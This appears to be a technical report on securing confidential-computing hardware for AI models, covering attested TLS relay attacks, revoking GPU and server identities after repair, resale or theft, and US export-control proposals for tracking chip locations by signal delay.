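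In a diversion attack, an attacker who controls the network redirects the user's connection from the intended machine to another running identical software. Both machines would produce acceptable reports, so the user knows what software is at the other end but not whose copy it is, and doesn't notice the switch. Sardar told an IETF mailing list that the protocol failed to authenticate the server even if the attestation worked perfectly. In slides from July, Sardar (2026) describes the underlying problem as tying the evidence to an unauthenticated server.

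In a relay attack, the user's connection ends at an attacker who presents a report from a genuine machine. To prevent this, designers put some value from the connection into the report, so that a report obtained for one connection won't fit another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list seven such methods, all of which deliver the report while the connection is still being set up:

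| Value placed in the report | Where developers have used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | None listed |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed |
| An early exporter, a value that TLS derives at the start of the connection | None listed |
| The server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, Meta's updated specification |
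| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An earlier IETF draft |

The researchers modelled each of the seven methods in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, and found that none prevented relay attacks. They had fixed the protocol's diversion problem before testing, so these results concern only relaying. Each value in the table is either public or one that an attacker can learn. Sardar and colleagues argue that the report must include a secret that only the two ends of the connection share.

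The published vulnerability in Cocos AI requires the attacker to extract the server's temporary TLS key. Sakurai argues that a report containing the server's public key can be relayed only if a private key has leaked, whereas a method that uses only a nonce is weaker. The ProVerif models cover only connections in which only the server proves its identity.

Sardar and colleagues compare the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with those of other attacks on confidential computing and conclude that attested TLS is one of the field's weakest links. The comparison is less informative than it looks because TEE.fail and WireTap have no scores, being physical attacks outside the manufacturers' threat models.

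Developers have acted on the findings. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, a vulnerable IETF draft was withdrawn in July, and Privasys moved to a different design in September. According to the September version of the document by Sardar and colleagues, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

The recommended design first sets up the encrypted connection, then sends through it an attestation report tied to a secret from that connection. In March, Sardar (2026) listed no known attacks on this approach. The design also lets the user ask for a new report later without reconnecting.

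Ownership checks can help against both diversion and relay attacks. Sakurai reasons that diversion is dangerous only if the other machine is somewhere an attacker can open it, and that checking the machine's owner rules this out. Google's MR_OWNER field would also expose a diversion to another customer's virtual machine within Google's cloud. For relay attacks, Sakurai assumes that a TLS key can leak only through a physical attack, which a well-guarded building prevents.

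Sardar and colleagues don't accept that assumption. The software inside the virtual machine usually generates its own TLS key, and may do so badly. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, and warn that a copied or restored virtual machine can generate the same key twice. An attacker who could predict the key could relay a report from a server in a guarded building, with a valid endorsement from its owner, without going near it.

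## Removing chips after repair, resale, theft or key compromise

A chip keeps its identity when it leaves the data centre. A GPU sent for repair still holds its device key, and a stolen server still matches the endorsement its owner signed. The operator therefore has to remove the chip from its own register, withdraw the endorsements that outsiders rely on, and sometimes have the chip removed from the manufacturer's list of valid certificates. These changes take effect at different speeds, and none of them can take back a key that a machine has already received.

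### Keys that machines already hold

Suspending a chip blocks only its future key requests. If the machine is still in its rack, staff should also shut down its confidential virtual machine to remove the keys held there. A stolen server loses the keys in its memory when the thief unplugs it, but keeps any key that the software saved to disk. Workloads should therefore fetch the model key at every start and never save it to disk.

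The operator can replace a login credential or the key to a customer database so that the old one no longer gives access to new data. Replacing a model key, however, protects only copies of the weights that nobody has decrypted yet.

### NVIDIA's certificate status service

The register affects only the key services that check it. A chip's manufacturer has to revoke its certificate for everyone else to reject the chip. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports a certificate's status as good, revoked or unknown. A verifier should refuse a GPU whose certificate status is unknown, because the service has not confirmed that the certificate is good. If a revocation is temporary, the reason given for it is a hold.

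A hold can apply to the reference files for the driver or the GPU's firmware instead of the GPU itself. NVIDIA also checks the certificates behind these files, and its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists "CERTHOLD" as one of their statuses. If a driver or firmware reference has been revoked, staff can install another version. If NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the GPU's own chain, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement.

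Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims gives the status and the reason for each certificate chain, so staff can identify the problem. Version 2.0 gives only true or false, so a revoked certificate looks the same as an expired one. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, its command-line verifier produces version 2.0 by default. The tool also has an option to continue when a reference file's certificate is on hold. An operator who leaves that option on will keep accepting driver or firmware versions that NVIDIA has put in doubt.

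A verifier that stores answers about revocation status could accept a GPU for up to a day after NVIDIA revoked it, since the sample answer in NVIDIA's documentation is valid for 24 hours. An attacker on the network could also replay an old "good" answer, unless the verifier sends a nonce and checks that the answer contains it. NVIDIA's sample command omits the nonce and skips the signature check. This is fine for a demonstration, but a production system that copied the command would accept a false answer.

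Sites without an internet connection rely on locally stored revocation data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an on-premises service, Trust Outpost, that keeps local copies of certificate status data. Intel likewise tells operators to set up a local cache for the revocation lists verifiers need. A revoked chip will keep passing attestation at such a site until somebody refreshes the cache.

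### Withdrawing an ownership endorsement

Accounts of Intel's ownership endorsements seem to differ on revocation. Flashbots, working from an earlier Intel technical report, wrote that a provider retiring or selling a server could reset it or make a "revocation request", and compared this with Intel's revocation of certificates for compromised hardware. The July 2026 draft by Bronk and colleagues defines no way to revoke a single endorsement.

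The accounts are compatible if the request concerns the certificate that Intel issues for the server's processor key. Once Intel revokes that certificate, the server's attestation report fails, even if the endorsement is still valid. If Flashbots meant a request to cancel the endorsement itself, the draft does not provide one. An owner should plan on the draft's version, in which an endorsement ends only through a factory reset, revocation of the signer's certificate, or expiry.

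A factory reset replaces the server's Platform Instance ID (PIID), so the old endorsement no longer matches the server, although its signature is still valid. Bronk and colleagues recommend a reset whenever a server changes owner. The owner can't reset a stolen server, though, and a reset doesn't affect a key that an attacker has already copied. The certificate for the copied key still contains the old PIID, so a forged report would match the old endorsement.

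Revoking the signer's certificate cancels every endorsement that depends on it. To limit the disruption, the draft suggests using a separate intermediate certificate for each fleet, customer or batch. If an owner has 1,000 servers in batches of 20, the theft of one server then means signing new endorsements for the other 19 in its batch instead of all 999 remaining servers. Revocation works only with verifiers that check whether the signer's certificates are still valid.

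### How long a stolen server stays endorsed

Without a reset or a revocation, the endorsement stays valid until it expires. Intel's generator sets a five-year lifetime by default, although the draft advises owners to keep lifetimes short and to override the default if they renew on a schedule. If someone steals a server six months after its owner signed a five-year endorsement, the endorsement stays valid for another four and a half years. The owner's key service can refuse the server on the day of the theft, but a hospital that checks only the endorsement will still see the owner's name.

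A 30-day lifetime cuts this to 30 days at most, provided that the owner stops renewing the endorsement at once. For 1,000 servers it requires

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{365}{30} \approx 12{,}167$$

signatures a year, or about 33 a day, which is very little work for a computer. Reliability is the larger cost, because a broken signing service would eventually leave healthy servers without endorsements. Renewing every 20 days would give staff ten days to fix it and raise the total to 18,250 signatures.

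An owner who doesn't know about the theft will keep renewing. If the endorsement lasts $T$ days and the owner takes $D$ days to notice the theft and stop renewing, the stolen server can remain endorsed for up to

$$E_{\max} = D + T$$

| Lifetime | Signatures a year for 1,000 servers | Longest exposure if the owner notices at once | Longest exposure if the owner notices after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
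| 5 years | 200 | 5 years | 5 years and 90 days |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 365 days | 455 days |
| 90 days | 4,056 | 90 days | 180 days |
| 30 days | 12,167 | 30 days | 120 days |
| 7 days | 52,143 | 7 days | 97 days |

If a theft goes unnoticed for 90 days, cutting the lifetime from 30 days to 7 shortens the exposure by 23 days. Noticing the theft after a week would shorten it by 83 days, so once the lifetime is below about a month, it makes more sense to spend money on finding missing servers.

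The thief may also be able to collect renewed endorsements. The draft lets an owner include a web address for fetching a fresh endorsement, and the address in its example contains the server's PIID. Anyone who has the server can find its PIID, so the owner has to stop both sending new endorsements to a missing server and publishing them online.

Short-lived signing certificates would need fewer signatures than short-lived endorsements. A verifier following the draft accepts an endorsement only while the signer's certificates are also valid. An owner could sign five-year endorsements in 50 batches, each with its own signing key and a 30-day certificate, and would then renew about 600 certificates a year instead of 12,000 endorsements. After a theft, the owner must revoke the certificate for that batch's key or let it expire, and endorse the other 19 servers in the batch with a new key. If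 the owner renewed the certificate, a thief could attach it to the old endorsement, because certificates sit outside the endorsement's signed part.

### Swapping an accelerator for repair

Suppose that one GPU in an eight-GPU server fails. The staff should work in this order:

1. Move the work to another server and shut down the confidential virtual machine.
2. Suspend the register entries for the host and the failed GPU.
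3. Fit an enrolled spare, and record who opened the server and where the old GPU went.
4. Inspect the memory sockets, attest the spare, and list it with its new host.
5. Have two people activate the spare and the host.
6. Retire the old GPU's entry when it leaves the building.

A model owner that keeps its own register needs the spare's identity before step 5, or its key service will reject the repaired server. Customers who rely on ownership endorsements don't need the spare's identity, because those endorsements cover only the host.

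If staff forget to suspend or retire the old GPU, it remains authorised wherever it ends up. The GPU is of little use alone, but an attacker who had also copied the host's key could use both to pass the pairing check. If staff skip the inspection, a dishonest technician can fit an interposer undetected during a routine repair.

A dead GPU can't prove its identity, so staff should retire the entry for the slot it came from, then compare that entry with the GPU's label. Otherwise a technician could keep a working GPU and send the manufacturer a broken one in its place. When a repaired GPU comes back, it should go through the same checks as a new delivery, including comparing its device key with the one on record. Intel suggests a similar check for its own platforms, in which the factory reads a separate identifier to verify a device that a customer has returned.

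Some repairs make a healthy GPU fail attestation. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses in the chip, which avoids replacing the whole GPU. This changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 report a mismatch. NVIDIA recommends upgrading the driver and says these failures are not a security vulnerability.

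There is a danger that staff will learn to ignore mismatches after a repair. They should accept the repair as the explanation only if the repair record mentions the memory channel and the mismatch disappears after the upgrade. If the mismatch remains in production mode with supported versions, NVIDIA advises the user to stop using the system.

Replacing the host's processor takes more preparation because the owner has to add the new processor's permanent identifier (PRID) to its inventory before it can safely endorse the rebuilt server. According to Benny_Intel, the first release of Intel's extraction tool can read a PIID from a platform manifest, a certificate or an attestation report, but can read PRIDs only from the manifest. Staff should therefore save the manifest as part of the repair.

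### Selling a server

An operator that sells a server has time to do everything in order, and should finish before the server leaves the building.

| Step | What goes wrong if staff skip it |
|---|---|
| 1. Retire the entries for the host and its GPUs | The key service still treats the buyer's server as authorised |
| 2. Stop renewing the endorsement | Anyone who copied the host's key can keep using the seller's name |
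| 3. Factory-reset the host | The buyer's server still matches the seller's endorsement |
| 4. Restart it and check that the PIID has changed | Nobody notices a failed reset |
| 5. Erase disks, passwords and management settings | The buyer may find data or a way into the seller's network |
| 6. Tell model owners and anyone who keeps a shared register | They continue to list the server under the seller's name |

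If members of a shared register can't change old entries, they have to add a new one recording that the server has left. The buyer should get the server's custody record, though the record can't prove that nobody copied the processor's key.

When GPUs are resold, a factory reset of the host doesn't change their device keys, so the seller can only remove the GPUs from its register. Asking NVIDIA to revoke their certificates would be a mistake, because the buyer could no longer use the GPUs for confidential computing.

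The procedure also assumes an honest seller. Flashbots warns that a malicious operator could pass endorsed servers to an accomplice without resetting them. The accomplice could then attack the hardware at home while its reports still named a respectable data centre. A customer could ask for an outside auditor to witness resets and check sold servers against the list of current endorsements.

### When a server is stolen

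A thief who takes a whole server has a host and GPUs that the register lists together, so pairing gives no protection. According to Flashbots, the server also keeps its PIID when it restarts. It can produce genuine attestation reports straight away, before the thief has extracted any key. If the key service sends it a model key, the thief can use an interposer to attack the protected memory afterwards. The owner should act in this order:

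1. Suspend the host and all its GPUs, and send the suspension directly to every key service instead of waiting for the next copy of the register.
2. Stop renewing the endorsement, revoke the signing certificate for its batch, and endorse the remaining servers again.
3. Search the log for keys released since somebody last saw the server in its rack.
4. Tell the model's owner, customers who rely on the endorsement, and anyone who keeps a shared register.
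5. Report the theft to the police, and ask Intel and NVIDIA to revoke the server's certificates.

Delaying step 1 puts the model at risk. If the key service accepts requests only from the data centre's network, staff have some extra time, because the thief would also have to get onto that network. Skipping step 2 leaves the endorsement valid for the periods in the table above. If staff suspend the host but forget the GPUs, the thief can sell the GPUs separately while the register still lists them as authorised.

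NVIDIA's site for device certificates has a page for reporting a compromise, and NVIDIA tells equipment makers to report security problems through their programme manager. An operator that buys through a server maker should settle in advance who will make the report and what proof of ownership NVIDIA needs. Otherwise it may spend the first days after a theft finding the right person.

If the police recover the server, its host should not return to confidential work, because the thief may have copied the processor's key.

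### When someone may have copied a key

An operator might suspect a key compromise after finding an interposer during a repair or seeing the same chip identity in two places. The server is still in its rack, but someone else may have a copy of the key, and the operator rarely knows when it was taken.

1. Suspend the host, disconnect it from the network, and photograph the inside before anyone removes anything.
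2. Find the date of the last inspection that found the server intact.
3. List every key released to the server since then, and replace those that can still protect something.
4. Suspend and inspect other servers that the same people could have reached.
5. Tell the model's owner and the customers whose data the server handled, and ask Intel to revoke its certificate.
6. Retire the host for good.

If the operator only removes the interposer and returns the server to service, the attacker's copy of the key will keep working, because the register will still list the chip. Skipping step 4 could leave a second interposer in the next rack.

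Staff should suspend the host without waiting for proof. At $2 per accelerator-hour, an idle server with eight accelerators costs $384 a day, so an operator can afford many false alarms if the server runs a valuable model. Manufacturer revocation is harder to reverse, so it can wait until the evidence is stronger.

A security update gives the processor a new certified key, so a verifier that requires the updated version should reject the copied key. This helps only if the attacker no longer has access to the server, since otherwise they can extract the new key too. Bronk and colleagues recommend renewing endorsements alongside these updates, which would give the owner a regular chance to check that it still has each server.

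### Noticing a forged identity

A forged report contains nothing that reveals the forgery, so the operator has to compare it with other records. One sign of forgery is the same chip identity appearing in two places at once. This sign is clearer for a GPU assigned to one virtual machine than for a host, which may run several confidential virtual machines and produce many legitimate reports. For hosts, the operator needs to compare each report with records of which virtual machines the host was running.

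Another check is to compare key requests with power records. If a server was switched off for repair at 2 p.m. and a key was requested under its identity at 3 p.m., somebody else probably has its processor key. The operator can also watch for requests to download a fresh endorsement for a server in storage.

Stock-takes reveal thefts, but reading labels is not enough because a thief could leave an empty case or a cheaper server behind. Staff should connect to each machine directly, send it a nonce and check that the right chip signs the response. If they check every server once every 90 days, a theft will go unnoticed for 45 days on average. An automatic alert when a listed server stops attesting would usually be much faster. Neither method detects a copied key, because the original server is still there and responds correctly.

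A careful attacker would avoid leaving most of these signs. They would use the key sparingly and only while the real server was running, copy the server's current firmware versions into the forged report, and send the request from a plausible network address. They might also target another company's verifier, whose logs the operator never sees.

Request volume wouldn't reveal a forged key request. If 1,000 servers each restart once a week, the key service handles 52,000 requests a year, and the attacker needs only one more. The operator can find that extra request by matching every key release to a planned start of a particular virtual machine on a particular host, because a forged request normally has no planned start. For model weights, the key service should make this comparison before it sends the key, because an alert the next morning would come after the attacker had decrypted the model.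 An attacker who can also create a false entry in the schedule, or answer in place of a real server as it restarts, would still receive the key.

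## What governments ask to know about where chips are

Like an operator's security team, export-control officials want to know which chips exist, where they are and who holds them. US rules forbid the sale of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs to China, so to stop smuggling, officials want to notice when a GPU licensed for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, leaves for a banned destination. The device key inside each GPU could serve both groups, but governments and operators would use their records of chips to guard against different people.

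### The evidence of smuggling

FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for tighter controls, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of restricted NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) covers the March indictment of a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that US prosecutors are also looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer, took part in smuggling. Megaspeed denies that it did.

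The dollar figure is an estimate relayed by a campaigner, and the two cases are still accusations. But NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). His acknowledgement leaves little doubt that smuggling happens, though the amount is uncertain.

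### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law on 9 December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026. Negotiators then added it to the annual defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

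The defence bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Only the Chip Security Act deals with finding chips after export. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out that act's duties as Representative Huizenga of Michigan proposed them in June. Negotiators may have changed details since, so a company preparing to comply should work from the December text.

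| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department would have to do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Tell Congress which checks it plans to require |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a check on covered chips sent to, or transferred within, a foreign country |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether the checks need strengthening |

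If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the final rule would be due at the end of December 2027. Commerce could take up to two years after each later assessment to impose stronger checks.

Huizenga's version allows several kinds of check, and Commerce could require different ones for different regions or companies:

- Inspectors audit the chips at the approved site.
- A US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, regularly confirms that all its chips are accounted for.
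- A trusted server measures how quickly the chip replies to a signal.
- The company uses some other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An operator with a good register of authorised chips could probably use the second option. A US company choosing it would have to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The register already records most of this.

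Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version weakens its audits by calling for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare. The June version uses the same word. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound for the same reason that an operator should choose which boards to inspect only after delivery. Commerce could fix this by requiring unannounced visits in the final rule.

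### Whether anyone must report a missing chip

Earlier versions of the Act would have required companies to report diversion. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill as introduced would have required export licence holders to report quickly if a chip was in the wrong place or had been diverted or tampered with. The House Rules Committee (2025) published an amendment in August 2025 that also made notification mandatory. Under the June 2026 version, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, so Commerce would decide whether to impose one.

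Any such duty would apply whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a banned destination. This is a much lower threshold than evidence of smuggling, because a broken GPU would also meet it. The operator in the earlier example, with 8,000 accelerators and a 5% yearly replacement rate, would have about 400 stop responding each year for ordinary reasons. Under the June version, Commerce would have to allow companies reasonable time to investigate or repair the check before reporting.

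Smugglers could use the same excuse and claim that a missing GPU broke down. An operator should therefore keep proof of what happened to each failed GPU, such as the manufacturer's receipt for the returned part.

Congress is also considering rewards for people who report smuggling. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and the bill went to the House. Whistleblowers could receive 10–30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). The reward would give a technician who saw servers being removed at night a strong reason to report it, without requiring any software.

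### Chips that stay put but serve someone else

A location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and every GPU will still be where its licence allows.

The Commerce Department dealt with this separately in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that overseas data centres need a US licence if they supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. If the points are the export rules' usual measure, the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

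Confidential computing makes this rule harder to enforce because it hides the customer's work from the data centre. The data centre can still know who is paying, so enforcement depends on customer records. NVIDIA now reportedly asks neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) for customer lists before it allocates chips to them.

### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA announced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers can use it to see their GPUs across data centres, monitor their health and check their integrity cryptographically. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November 2026 that NVIDIA will require neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA also plans to keep visiting customers' sites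 to check that its products are still there.

NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The same article cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to identify the country in most cases. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that NVIDIA confirmed the tool could indicate a chip's country but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

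According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool infers location from server telemetry, which the server reports about itself, and from communication delay. The delay is stronger evidence because whoever controls a server may be able to change what its software reports but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

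In a delay check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and times the reply. The signal has to travel both ways, so if the round trip takes time $t$, the distance $d$ between the landmark and the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives a tighter limit.

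| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | Farthest if the whole route is fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 45 km | 30 km |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 50 ms | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

The middle column is the safer one to use against an adversary, because a radio link can carry signals faster than fibre.

The reply time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply is very little evidence that the chip is far away, because congested networks and indirect cable routes can delay a reply from next door. An official who treated every slow reply as evidence of smuggling would wrongly accuse many companies with poor network connections.

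How quickly a chip must reply depends on the distance to the nearest border. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,500 km from the Chinese mainland, so a reply to a landmark in the city within 10 ms would rule out the mainland as the chip's location. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the border, so the reply there would have to arrive in less than about a millisecond.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Even so, a circle with a radius of 32 km covers about 3,200 square kilometres, enough for a whole city with many data centres and other buildings. This is precise enough for a government that only needs to know which country the chip is in, but an AI company worried about memory interposers needs to know which building it is in and who can open the server.

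The chip also has to reply quickly, and ordinary attestation is too slow. If a GPU took 50 milliseconds to sign its reply, about as long as an Intel attestation report took in Rezabek and colleagues' tests on Google Cloud, the limit would be 7,500 km even if the GPU were in the same room as the landmark. A designer can avoid this by signing before the clock starts:

1. The landmark and the GPU agree on a temporary secret, and the GPU proves its identity by signing its side of the exchange.
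2. The landmark sends a random number and starts the clock.
3. The GPU combines the number with the secret in a very fast calculation and sends back the answer.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the answer.

The temporary secret must stay inside the GPU. If the owner could read it, they could give it to a computer near the landmark and ship the GPU elsewhere.

### What a stolen device key does to the check

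A delay check resists the relay attacks that defeat ordinary attestation. If a smuggler puts a computer in Malaysia that forwards each challenge to a GPU in China, the extra distance delays the reply.

A stolen device key removes this protection. The smuggler can put a copy of the key on a cheap computer at the approved site, and that computer will answer every challenge on time. The landmark then measures the distance to that computer instead of the distance to the chip.

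Extracting keys would cost smugglers more than it would cost thieves of model weights. One key can be enough to obtain a model, but each GPU has its own key, so hiding 1,000 smuggled GPUs takes 1,000 keys. Nobody has published a way to extract even one from a data-centre GPU. A flaw that let software read the keys would lower the cost for smugglers, because they could then copy keys in bulk. The June version of the Act would have Commerce estimate the cost of defeating the checks "at-scale", which is the right figure for smuggling, though the cost of extracting a single key matters more for confidential computing.

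It's easier to disconnect the GPUs and let them stop responding. Someone then has to notice the missing responses and visit the site, so a delay check can't replace inspectors.

### A government's list and an operator's register

The June version would let Commerce keep a record of covered chips, including each one's location and current user. Commerce could demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, selling, transporting or physically guarding chips bound for other countries. The record would have a different use from an operator's register, though the two sound similar.

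| | Commerce's record | Operator's register |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Officials, using information from companies | The operator's staff |
| What it permits | Nothing by itself; the export licence allows the chip to be there | The chip may receive a model key |
| Whom it guards against | Smugglers, who may include the chip's buyer | Forgers with a key from an unlisted chip |
| Which chips it covers | Data-centre accelerators outside the US | All the operator's accelerators and hosts |
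| How precisely it locates a chip | Well enough to rule out a banned country | Site, rack and host |
| Whether anyone has checked for tampering | Not recorded | Recorded before the chip can be used |

A chip can therefore be acceptable on one list but not the other. If an operator legally sells a GPU to a stranger in the same country, Commerce may have no objection, but the operator must retire the GPU's entry at once. If an operator moved its own inspected server to a banned country, Commerce would object even though the operator could keep the entry.

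The June version excludes CPUs, which is its biggest gap for confidential computing because custody of the host's processor matters most. It also exempts chips inside the US, where many of the most valuable models run.

An operator should never copy a government list into its register automatically. A chip can have an export licence without anyone having checked it for an interposer, and anyone who corrupted the government's database could add their own chip to the register.

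### The dispute over tracking

Supporters mostly argue that existing enforcement can't keep up. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", and FDD Action calls location checks an answer to "a critical enforcement gap". The CAIS Action Fund argues that with such checks, officials could approve more exports because they would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes the Act as "a measured approach".

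Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Act, arguing that it would make American chip companies more competitive, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, NVIDIA's representatives said in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm Foster's account. But its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that country-level tracking is infeasible.

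Cost and delay are more persuasive objections. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells NVIDIA servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the recent US measures were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks, and worried about "vilifying an entire region". He would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Beijing objects to the whole package of US measures and called it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

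The CAIS Action Fund says that delay checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". This is plausible for the check, which shows only that a particular GPU is switched on and roughly where it is. It's less plausible for Commerce's record, which would name the user of every exported chip. A foreign hospital or defence ministry might not want the US government to have that list.

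The record would also be commercially sensitive and attractive to attackers. A competitor could use it to work out how many GPUs a company had bought and where it was expanding, and a thief could find out which buildings to target. The June version directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger checks, and to study whether those checks could introduce new vulnerabilities.

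It also says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would disable it outside a permitted area. NVIDIA already has a weaker form of remote disabling, because it can end a GPU's use for confidential work by revoking its certificate. A government with a list of device identities would know which certificates to ask NVIDIA to revoke. Revocation would be welcome after a theft, but a foreign customer might reasonably fear it in a trade dispute.

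Using the same device identities would still save work and could catch forgeries. If a GPU answered a landmark from one country but the operator's register listed it in another, someone should investigate both records. An operator can get most of this benefit by sharing only each GPU's public device key, country and legal owner with officials. Rack positions, host pairings and the names of the models on each server should stay private, because officials don't need them to detect smuggling.

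### What guidance on model weights asks of hardware

Guidance on protecting model weights addresses theft of the weights from a chip rather than theft of the chip itself. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, the top two of which are meant to resist the most capable state hackers.

A location check does not help meet RAND's demand for TEEs that resist physical attack, because a GPU can be in an approved country, with an approved owner, and still be in a server with an interposer on its memory bus. An AI company aiming for RAND's top security levels therefore has to make up for the weakness of today's processors with guarded buildings, inspections and a short register.

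The 2026 NIST draft by Bartock and colleagues is less demanding, since its example policy doesn't check which individual chip is requesting a key.
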